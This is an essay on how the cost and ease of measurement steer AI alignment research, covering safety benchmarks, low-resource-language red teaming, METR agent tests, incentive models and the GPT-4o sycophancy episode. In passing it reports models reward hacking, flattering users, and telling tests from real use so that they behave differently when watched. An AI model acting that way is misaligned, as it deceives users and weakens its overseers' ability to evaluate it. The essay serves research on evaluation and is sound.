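# How the convenience of measurement shapes where alignment effort goes

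## What alignment researchers measure and what a measurement costs

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend without causing harm. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of that work is training and testing. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes its alignment work as building the datasets and environments that train the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, and then testing whether it stays honest and harmless "under a broad range of circumstances". Each test takes money and labour, and some circumstances cost far more to test than others.

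### Training data, tests and graders

In a common recipe for safety training, developers first train a model on requests paired with good answers. They then train it on preference data, in which each request has two answers with the better one marked, to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset, has about 70,000 English requests with labels for 19 categories of harm. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) used it as source material for safety data in Hausa, a West African language with, by the paper's count, more than 200 million speakers. No dataset contains every situation a model will encounter, so developers rely on safe behaviour transferring from the settings where they trained or tested it to other settings.

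The most common test is the benchmark, a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. In *Safety by Measurement*, Grey and Segerie (2025) trace the idea to computer vision, where a shared set of 70,000 handwritten digits allowed teams to compare their scores directly from 1998 onward. They also quote the computer scientist David Patterson: "For better or worse, benchmarks shape a field."

Red teaming is less orderly. Testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly so they can find its faults before users do. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A single-turn attack consists of one message and one reply, while a multi-turn attack takes place over a longer exchange. Some red teaming needs rare expertise. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months.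 Anthropic calls it an important objective to turn what the experts know into automated tests that anyone on the team can repeat.

A person or a program then has to judge the replies. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) describes the options. Keyword matching is simple but doesn't account for meaning. A trained classifier needs labelled examples in the language being tested. Grading by a language model comes close to human judgement in English but is unreliable in languages the model handles badly. Human review remains the standard where culture and nuance matter.

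Companies gather many of these results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, covers topics including safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, sabotage and dangerous capabilities. Outsiders dispute how much such cards prove. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the card is in places more reassuring than its evidence justifies, partly because the models used as judges closely resembled the model being assessed.

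Nearly every test measures a proxy, something that stands in for what the tester cares about. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of naming the capital of Laos unprompted, which is a different kind of evidence from picking Vientiane from a list with London, Paris and Rome. A proxy can also fail outright. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that some of the company's models scored a perfect zero on a test of social bias, and that staff discovered the models were not answering the questions only after a colleague asked. Lemofouet and colleagues found a similar problem in Hausa. Their untuned model "refused" all 500 harmful requests, but it could not write Hausa well enough to produce a harmful answer. The grader rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality, and many were garble.

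### The parts of the cost

The cost of a measurement includes writing the items, running the model, grading the answers and checking that graders agree. It also depends on how often others can reuse the test. Three cases show how much these parts can vary: a multiple-choice question in English; a software job that would take a skilled person a week, given to an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps); and a multi-turn conversation in Hausa in which the user wants something harmful.

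Even questions written in English take work to produce. The bias test that misled Anthropic took about two person-years to build, spread over eight people and six months, and one of the company's engineers needed another week to get it running. But Anthropic also found that models could generate new multiple-choice tests in minutes, where people took days or months, though people still had to check the items.

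That shortcut is not yet available for agent tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. People therefore build the tasks, and other people establish how hard they are. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR contracted professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on most of the tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At that rate, a 40-hour attempt costs at least $2,000 even if the person doesn't finish the task. Even so, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon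 trend*, points out that some task times rest on few human attempts, and others are estimates because no human succeeded.

Safety tests for agents also have to look real, which takes extra engineering. In November 2026, METR's *Notes* reported on a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. The study found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like bait.

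For Hausa, people who know the language are the scarce resource. Lemofouet and colleagues translated 10,000 examples with Google Translate, then had people correct 3,000 of them in four passes, for fluency, meaning, register and local setting. The pass for meaning mattered because machine translation softens harmful language, which can leave a supposedly dangerous answer harmless. Translation also keeps the original's cultural references, so one of their Hausa test prompts asks how to steal candles from Bath and Body Works, an American chain of shops. These examples were all single requests, whereas a conversation needs several plausible turns, each in Hausa that a real user might type.

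Running the model makes the agent task expensive. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which companies bill), so a 200-token question cost about a third of a cent to ask. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or under two dollars a run, but costs vary widely. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), testing one frontier model once on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks, can cost $2,829. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 for one agent on eight benchmarks. Most of those tasks are much shorter than a week's work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR allowed models to spend up to $10,000 on one long research problem.

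A single run of an agent is also weak evidence. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which success can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed in all eight runs. Repeating the leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. METR runs each task six times, for roughly 1,000 runs per model, and the process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks and tasks need repair. The Hausa conversation needs little computing by comparison, but a person or another model has to read each reply before writing the user's next message.

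A program grades the English question by comparing one letter with an answer key. A program can also check some agent tasks, but METR still searches the runs for reward hacking, where a model earns the score without doing the job, and several human reviewers examine the suspicious ones. Grading work that has no single right answer costs more. PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can replicate 20 machine-learning papers, has 8,316 separate grading criteria. Hugging Face puts the price of grading one paper at $66 with a cheap model and about $830 with a stronger one.

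Lemofouet and colleagues saved on grading by using a single model, Gemini, and they warn that it makes mistakes. In one of their examples, a tuned model was asked what *dahu* is (a food made from millet). The model answered in fluent Hausa that *dahu* was an organisation for looking after animals, and Gemini marked the answer helpful and of high quality.

Anyanwu and colleagues paid for people instead. They put 1,200 prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin to six models and computed their results from a sample of 2,160 replies. Two native speakers scored each reply on three yes-or-no questions, which makes 12,960 judgements. They then had to check that the two graders agreed, and raw agreement flatters, because two people who rarely mark anything as harmful will agree mostly by chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

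κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of replies on which the graders agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each grader marks one reply in ten as harmful. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so even 91% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5. Anyanwu and colleagues required a kappa of at least 0.60 and got values between 0.64 and 1.00. Adjudicating the remaining disagreements then changed 341 scores. Checking agreement and resolving disagreements is unnecessary when there is an answer key, and takes more work for long conversations because graders have more to disagree about.

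Reuse widens the gap further. Anyone can copy a file of English questions, and most of the questions can be dropped. Hugging Face describes work that shrank MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, from 14,000 items to 100 with an error of about 2%. Researchers have cut the computing for such fixed tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but the best factor for agent tests is between 2 and 3.5. An agent's score also applies only to a particular pairing of model and scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing from the public data because running them is expensive. A new model can reuse only the opening of the Hausa conversation, because the user's second message responds to what the old model said.

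All tests become less useful as models improve, but some cost far more to replace. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, Lee reports, METR could only place its ability between 5 and 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, but in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

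The English question needs the least of every resource. The agent task needs a lot of computing and engineering, which a rich company can buy. The Hausa conversation needs a lot of time from qualified native speakers, and money alone does not produce more of them quickly.

### The streetlight and three separate claims

Four habits of safety testing sit at the cheap end of these costs:

- English first: researchers write tests and training data in English and translate later, if at all.
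- Short tests: a test ends after one reply or a brief task, while real use can run for days.
- Text only: red teamers type their attacks and seldom use images, sound or video.
- Chat format: testers judge what a model says in answer to a message, even where users will let it act.

These habits raise the suspicion that researchers are searching where it is easiest to look, which social scientists call the streetlight effect. The name comes from an old joke in which a policeman helps a drunk man search for his keys under a streetlight. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether he is sure he dropped them there, and the man says he lost them in the park but is looking here because this is where the light is.

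Applied to alignment, the joke combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that some languages, task lengths, media and formats get little safety testing or training relative to their importance. Researchers can check much of this by counting tests and comparing the counts with how people use the models.

Another claim is that the expense and difficulty of measurement cause the unevenness. A count can't establish this, because the unevenness could also come from companies following their paying customers or researchers having narrow ideas of harm. There is some direct evidence on a small scale. Anyanwu and colleagues write that API fees and limited access to graphics processors restricted which models they tested, that a shortage of qualified annotators led them to edit machine translations into Yoruba instead of translating from scratch, and that they left multi-turn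 attacks for future work. These constraints limited a team that had already chosen a neglected subject. They don't explain why other teams chose English, and a list of them isn't enough to show that easy measurement steers a whole field over time.

The remaining claim, that the unevenness does harm, depends on whether good behavior carries over from well-tested settings to thinly tested ones. If a model that refuses a dangerous request in an English chat also refuses it on the fifth turn of a chat in Hausa, and behaves as well on day four of an agent task, then thin coverage of those settings does little harm. Otherwise, the failures appear in deployment, among users whose language or kind of work nobody tested.

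The man in the streetlight joke looks foolish because he knows his keys are in the park, but alignment researchers mostly do not know where the worst failures lie. A survey showing that nine in ten safety tests were in English would settle the claim about coverage, but it would neither support nor weaken the claims about cause and harm.

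## The case that easy measurement draws effort away from harder problems

Anyone who claims that easy measurement shifts a whole field's effort has to explain how this could happen when most people in the field want to prevent harm. The alignment researcher John Wentworth offered an explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He retells the streetlight joke and argues that most AI safety researchers work on easy problems when they should work on the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives.

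### How a field could drift towards easy problems

Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each with a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even where people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, realizes she has no workable approach, and moves to governance work. In another version, she continues until she burns out or her funders notice that she has produced nothing. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question to help a human judge decide. He soon has small but tangible results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to matter, but this is very hard to measure, whereas it is easy to see that he has made progress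 on something.

In this account, a field can drift toward easy problems even if nobody prefers easy work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 100 researchers, half on an easy problem and half on a hard one. Each year a tenth of those on the easy problem leave, as do half of those on the hard one, and the newcomers who replace them split evenly between the two. After one year the split is 60 to 40, after two years it is 67 to 33, and it eventually settles at about 83 to 17. The calculation doesn't depend on the value of the work, so the field would drift the same way if the hard problem were worthless. Wentworth accepts this and notes that, under his model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones to work on.

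Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because newcomers gravitate towards easy problems even before a funder has judged them. Another of his characters, Carol, also studies latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system could make a problem undetectable by tampering with its sensors, leaving researchers with nothing to check their fixes against. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, doesn't see where to start, and goes back to something easier. Wentworth calls this flinching away, and he thinks people find reasons for it afterwards. Carol may tell herself that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most often she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

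These models explain how a drift could happen, but Wentworth assumes that it has happened and links to earlier essays for arguments that researchers are looking in the wrong place. The flinching model is also hard to test, because he holds that a researcher who loses one rationalization will soon find another. One later reviewer on the forum thought the post did more harm than good. The reviewer wrote that Wentworth had got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The reviewer also argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct preference for problems people can make progress on, and repeated the researcher Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway.

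The post is also difficult to apply to languages, task lengths, media and formats, because Wentworth has conceptually hard problems in mind. He puts most of the blame on recruitment, arguing that people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc would see ways to start on the hard problems and so would neither flinch nor leave. That diagnosis doesn't fit a neglected language. Someone who plans a multi-turn test in Hausa knows what to do next but lacks native speakers and the money to pay them. The flinching model mostly doesn't cover this person, but the selection model does, because it requires only that one kind of work produces results sooner and that funders respond to results.

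### What a reward for measured work does to the rest

Selection changes who stays in a field. Economists have also studied how one person shifts effort when an employer can measure only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces the problem with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests instead of encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

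In the simplest version of the model, a worker spends m hours on a task that the employer can measure and u hours on one that it can't. The employer pays a fixed wage w plus a reward a for each measured hour. The personal cost of working, C, depends only on the total number of hours. The worker's payoff is then:

payoff = w + a·m − C(m + u)

Now move one hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one. The total is unchanged, so the cost is too, but pay rises by a. The worker gains from every such swap. For any reward above zero, however small, the best choice is therefore to spend no time at all on the unmeasured task. (In the full model measurement is noisy, which makes pay risky, but this step stays the same.)

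If performance earns no reward, the worker gains nothing by favouring either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so they will do some without a bonus and will divide their time as the employer asks. Suppose also that the job is worthless if the worker neglects the unmeasured part. The best contract is then a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure the other part perfectly. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), published when Holmstrom shared the economics prize, applies the result to teachers, saying that a fixed salary would give a more balanced mix of test preparation and skills such as independent thinking.

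Tasks don't always compete hour for hour, and Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat the case where they compete less, or not at all. Here the worker has some reason of their own to do the unmeasured task, as many teachers do. If measurement is exact and the worker spends time on both tasks, the best reward is:

a = Vm − d × Vu

Vm is the value of one more hour on the measured task, and Vu is the same for the unmeasured task. The term d is the number of hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one. Suppose Vm is 1 and Vu is 4. If each extra measured hour displaces 15 minutes of the other work, the best reward is 1 − 0.25 × 4, or zero. If it displaces half an hour, the employer should penalize the measured work. But d can also be negative. If practice at the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, so that each extra measured hour adds 15 minutes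 of the other, the best reward is 2, twice the value of the measured hour alone.

Much of the disagreement about easy measurement in alignment can be read as being about the sign of d. Rewarding work on short English tests does damage if it draws away people who would otherwise have studied long conversations or agents, but it helps both kinds of work if people gain tools and skills that they later use in those harder settings.

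A reviewer who can count results but can't observe how much harm they prevent is in much the same position as the employer in the model. The situations differ in that alignment researchers don't earn a bonus for each benchmark, many of them chose the work because they care about the outcome, and their publications, grants and jobs depend on many different people rather than one employer.

The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from firms. Electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent representatives where they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food franchise owners kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Both patterns fit employers who weaken incentives because they know that rewarding measurable work can draw effort away from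 other work. Neither shows that researchers neglect hard problems because reviewers count papers. Evidence for that has to come from studies of how scientists choose what to work on.

### Reward per week and value per week

The credit researchers get can differ from the value of their work. Suppose one researcher tests models with single English messages, and another tests them in multi-turn Hausa conversations. Reviewers give each finished result the same credit, because they can judge whether it is sound and new but not how much harm it will prevent.

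| | English, single-turn | Hausa, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks per result | 2 | 10 |
| Units of harm prevented per result | 1 | 8 |
| Credit per result | 1 | 1 |
| Credit per week | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Units of harm prevented per week | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Over 50 working weeks, the English researcher finishes 25 results and prevents 25 units of harm, while the Hausa researcher finishes 5 results and prevents 40 units. A hiring committee that compares their publication lists will prefer the English researcher by a wide margin.

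Suppose the harder result takes k times as long and prevents n times as much harm. The easier result is then the better use of time only if n is smaller than k. In the example, k is 5 and n is 8, so the researcher should choose the harder result. If the Hausa result prevented only 4 units of harm, it would be worth 0.4 units a week, and the researcher who chased credit would also do the most good, but only by luck, because equal credit favours the quicker result whatever n is. Credit would reliably lead researchers to the more valuable work only if reviewers awarded it in proportion to the harm prevented.

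The comparison should use n for the next result, not the average one. After hundreds of English studies, another may find little that is new, while an early study in Hausa may find faults that any competent tester would notice. Using the next result therefore makes convenience look worse.

The other complication is transfer, which favors the convenient choice. A fix that the English researcher finds may also prevent some harm to Hausa speakers. If that extra benefit exceeds 0.6 units, the English result is worth more than 0.8 units a week, and the convenient choice is right again. That threshold is less than a tenth of the harm one Hausa result prevents, so on these numbers even weak transfer reverses the answer. Nobody can therefore show that the field is misallocating effort just by comparing the time and money that results take. Researchers can estimate k from timesheets and invoices,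 but to estimate n they have to find out what goes wrong in settings that few people have tested.

### Whether solving visible problems speeds up deployment

In that example, the worst that convenience can do is waste researchers' time. Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI risk, thinks it may do active harm. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily see and understand it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. His argument has four steps:

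1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a legible problem remains open, but there is a high risk that they will deploy one with illegible problems unsolved.
2. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, which researchers and funders are also likely to overlook.
4. If some of those illegible problems threaten human survival, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value.

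Wei Dai concludes that the most important work is making illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. He ranks this above working on the problems directly, because a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem its leaders don't recognize.

The argument depends on whether solving legible problems brings deployment forward. In a hypothetical case, a company will deploy a system once it has solved a legible problem, which will take three years. An illegible problem will take five years, so researchers will be two years short of solving it at deployment. If extra effort solves the legible problem in one year, they will be four years short. But if the company was going to deploy after one year regardless, the extra effort makes the deployed system safer without reducing the time available for the illegible problem.

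Several people who replied doubted that companies wait at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Wei Dai answered a similar objection by restricting the argument to safety problems that are likely to hold up deployment. The argument still holds with that restriction, but it applies to fewer problems, perhaps very few.

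Another reply addressed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, which had prompted the post. The commenter called the post's argument far too simplified and said that a mediocre model spec, the document that describes how a model should behave, would hardly slow Anthropic down. Without Carlsmith, the commenter argued, the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The commenter also thought that more legible problems tend to be easier to make progress on, which is the core of the case for working where results can be checked.

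Wei Dai had anticipated a different objection, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that some legible problems may be prerequisites for less legible ones. For example, work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, may build the knowledge and skills that researchers will need to align much more capable systems. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this is the case where d is negative. Wei Dai questions how strong the dependency is, and asks whether still less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

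The idea may also be less new than he believed. One commenter quoted a 2023 talk in which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris imagined a company close to deploying a transformative AI system and asked what technical research could do now to improve its alignment plan. The commenter inferred that many researchers already look for problems that companies overlook. On that reading, the dispute is about which problems companies will notice without help as models become more capable. For example, if long conversations in Hausa go badly wrong in public, no one will need to make the problem legible.

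The argument applies more to solving problems than to testing for them. Another commenter observed that repeated successful attacks on models and failed defences could support a more cautious policy. If models fail an English jailbreak test that is easy to run, leaders have a reason to delay deployment. The danger Wei Dai describes begins when models pass the test and leaders treat the score as permission to deploy.

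Legibility is also different from low measurement cost, though the two often go together. One of Wei Dai's examples of a legible problem is a model that helps with terrorism on demand, which testers can check for in a short English chat. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes harder cases that nobody can score cheaply, such as the concentration of power after AI transforms the economy and whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy. A model that becomes less safe during a long Hausa conversation falls in between, because an executive can understand the problem in one sentence but a company would have to spend a lot to find out how bad it is.

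Wentworth also replied, and he was suspicious of an argument that people should avoid straightforwardly good work because others might respond badly to it. He worried instead that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and his central example was RLHF.

### User approval against testers' unease

An episode at OpenAI in April 2025 resembles what Wentworth describes. On 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

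OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

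A thumbs-up is very easy to collect, but it records only what someone thought of an answer at the time, not how weeks of flattery affect them. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI could have caught the problem before launch, when some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But its automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its deployment process, so the testers had no measurements to support their impressions. The company launched because users in the trial had responded well, and a week later it said this was the wrong decision.

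Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. The reporters write that "performance metrics won out over vibes" when the time came to decide.

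Much the same thing happened when OpenAI withdrew HH. The company went back to GG, a version from March, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the model's gains in maths, science and coding.

The episode is good evidence that a company under pressure to decide may trust a favourable number over an expert's unease, but much weaker evidence that sycophancy went untested because it was hard to test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022 and that OpenAI was working on its own. By OpenAI's account, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Being too agreeable with ordinary users didn't fit that idea of harm, even if it was easy to test for.

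Commercial motives are just as hard to rule out. OpenAI could easily measure how often people returned to ChatGPT, but it did so because the answer mattered to the business, and in early 2023 it hired an audience-measurement company to do this. Wentworth's post contains a similar ambiguity. He imagines the head of an AI company choosing between two safety thinkers and adopting a version of whichever view lets the company keep racing, which is convenient for reasons unrelated to measurement.

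After the failed update, OpenAI promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, a less validating model that some users found cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo of goals that included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

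## The case for working where results can be checked

OpenAI's testers were right to feel uneasy about GPT-4o, but the company couldn't have known that from the feeling alone. People who defend checkable work start from this problem. Alignment researchers have strong, conflicting intuitions about where the danger lies, and they can work for years on a wrong one if they don't test it.

The reviewer who thought Wentworth's post did more harm than good argued that theorists disagree about what the core problems of alignment are. Paul Christiano, for example, once wrote a 27-point list of disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. Most people's picture of the problem must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a researcher who refuses to leave a hard problem may be persisting with an irrelevant one. The reviewer's example was decision theory, the study of what makes a choice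 rational. The reviewer guessed that it once took about 30% of alignment researchers' time, and considered that too much. Convenience may have influenced even that choice, because the institute behind much of the work saw several problems that needed solving and was best able to hire for this one.

On this view, researchers should weigh how tractable a problem is as well as how much it matters, and convenience does harm only when they can't also judge relevance. Some "core problems" aren't yet problems anyone can work on. For example, "nobody knows what goes on inside the network" describes a gap in knowledge. Researchers can work on removing one piece of knowledge from a trained model, because they can fail at it and find out why.

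### How a check exposes mistakes

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of the brain that predicted the emotions. A scan divides the brain into so many small regions that a few will match by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar failures in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Several popular methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against a rival explanation.

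The dead salmon study supports checking results, because one cheap scan exposed a fault in a method that many laboratories trusted. It also shows that measurement alone isn't a check, since the faulty analyses had produced numbers all along. Someone had to think of a case where the right answer was obviously no brain activity.

### Shared tests, stand-ins and short deadlines

When researchers share a test, one group can build on another's result without first arguing about whether it is good. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, shows how quickly this can happen. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that one of the company's models found a better way to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training. Six successive record entries, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890,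 cited the idea. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, which had seen the OpenAI model's entry and built on it.

Nobody has an equivalent of the step count for alignment as a whole. Another commenter under Wentworth's post argued that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like progress at the time. For years, sceptics held that neural networks learned surface patterns without getting closer to real understanding. They had a point, yet scaling up those networks worked, and research aimed directly at understanding did no better. Many academics disliked GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and few people noticed the paper on scaling laws at first. Wentworth replied that an observer can often tell when alignment work is making no progress on the hard problem, even indirectly. He proposed asking whether the work will still be relevant after researchers have solved the rest of the problem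 and much else has changed.

Easy cases can also stand in for hard ones. Geneticists learned much about human heredity from fruit flies because flies and people share much of the same genetic machinery. Flies also breed quickly and cost little to keep. Short English chats could serve alignment researchers in the same way if the training that makes a model refuse in English changes something the model also relies on in Hausa.

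The remaining argument concerns time. Suppose a project takes T years and is worthless if dangerous AI systems arrive before it is finished. Let h be the chance that they arrive in any given year, and V the project's value if it finishes in time. Then:

expected value = V × (1 − h)^T

To break even with an 18-month project, a ten-year project has to be worth about 1.5 times as much if h is 5%, and about 6.7 times as much if h is 20%. People who expect dangerous systems soon therefore have a reason to prefer quick results even if they aren't avoiding harder problems. But the formula overstates the case for the quick project, because it assumes that a finding about today's models will still be useful when the dangerous ones arrive.

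### From crude measures to better ones

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) states that "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." The company uses fixed tests for known risks, monitors models during training and internal use, and runs adversarial audits, which deliberately stress a model's alignment. It acknowledges that each approach has shortcomings.

OpenAI discusses whether the results of fixed tests hold outside the test (external validity) and whether the model can tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Elsewhere, OpenAI researchers report that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Fixed tests also cover only failures that someone has seen or predicted, a limit that OpenAI describes when comparing them with Deployment Simulation, its method of testing models on the openings of real conversations.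 Monitoring can detect a failure only after it has begun. An audit that finds nothing may mean only that the auditors looked in the wrong places.

Defenders of checkable work expect the first measures to be crude and to improve as people find their failures. In 2026, for example, OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, then wrote new tests based on the incidents. It reports that improving on these tests "in turn led to safer behavior once deployed in production". It gives no figures, and it added a new monitoring system at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much the tests contributed.

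Critics can cite the same episode, because the company extended its measures to long tasks only after a model had caused trouble on them. This was tolerable because access was limited and someone was watching, but it would be a bad way to learn about a failure that nobody can undo.

Outsiders can at least inspect a written test, which they can't do with a hunch. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week pilot in which the research group's staff will work inside OpenAI and judge how well its alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

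### Interpretability as judgement or retreat

The two views conflict most openly over interpretability, partly because Wentworth had largely exempted it from his complaint. In the comments under his post, he called it much closer to what he imagined a field without streetlighting would look like. He thought it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as he expected the world to have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems' inner workings before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. Between December 2025 and December 2026, two of the best-known interpretability teams announced that full understanding was no longer their main goal.

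The first was Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

Much of the case rests on the team's disappointing work in 2024 on sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a short list of features, which researchers hope will match recognisable concepts. Researchers scored them on how accurately they rebuilt the original activity and how few features they needed. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say how much error was acceptable or what a better score would allow anyone to do. It learned more from practical tasks. The team had predicted that detectors built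 on sparse autoencoders would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't, though the method was useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. The ambitious programme, too, had relied on a score that was easy to compute but only loosely connected to its goal.

Nanda and colleagues now begin with a real problem on the way to safe AI, which they call a North Star, and then choose a proxy task they can test on current models. Success on the task should convince them that they have made progress on the real problem. If exploratory work shows no promise after about two weeks, they aim to drop it or consciously decide to continue.

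Nanda and colleagues take their model case from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests, which made the score less reassuring. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple technique. Nanda and colleagues note that the result could be confounded if the subtracted direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, though they doubt that it did.

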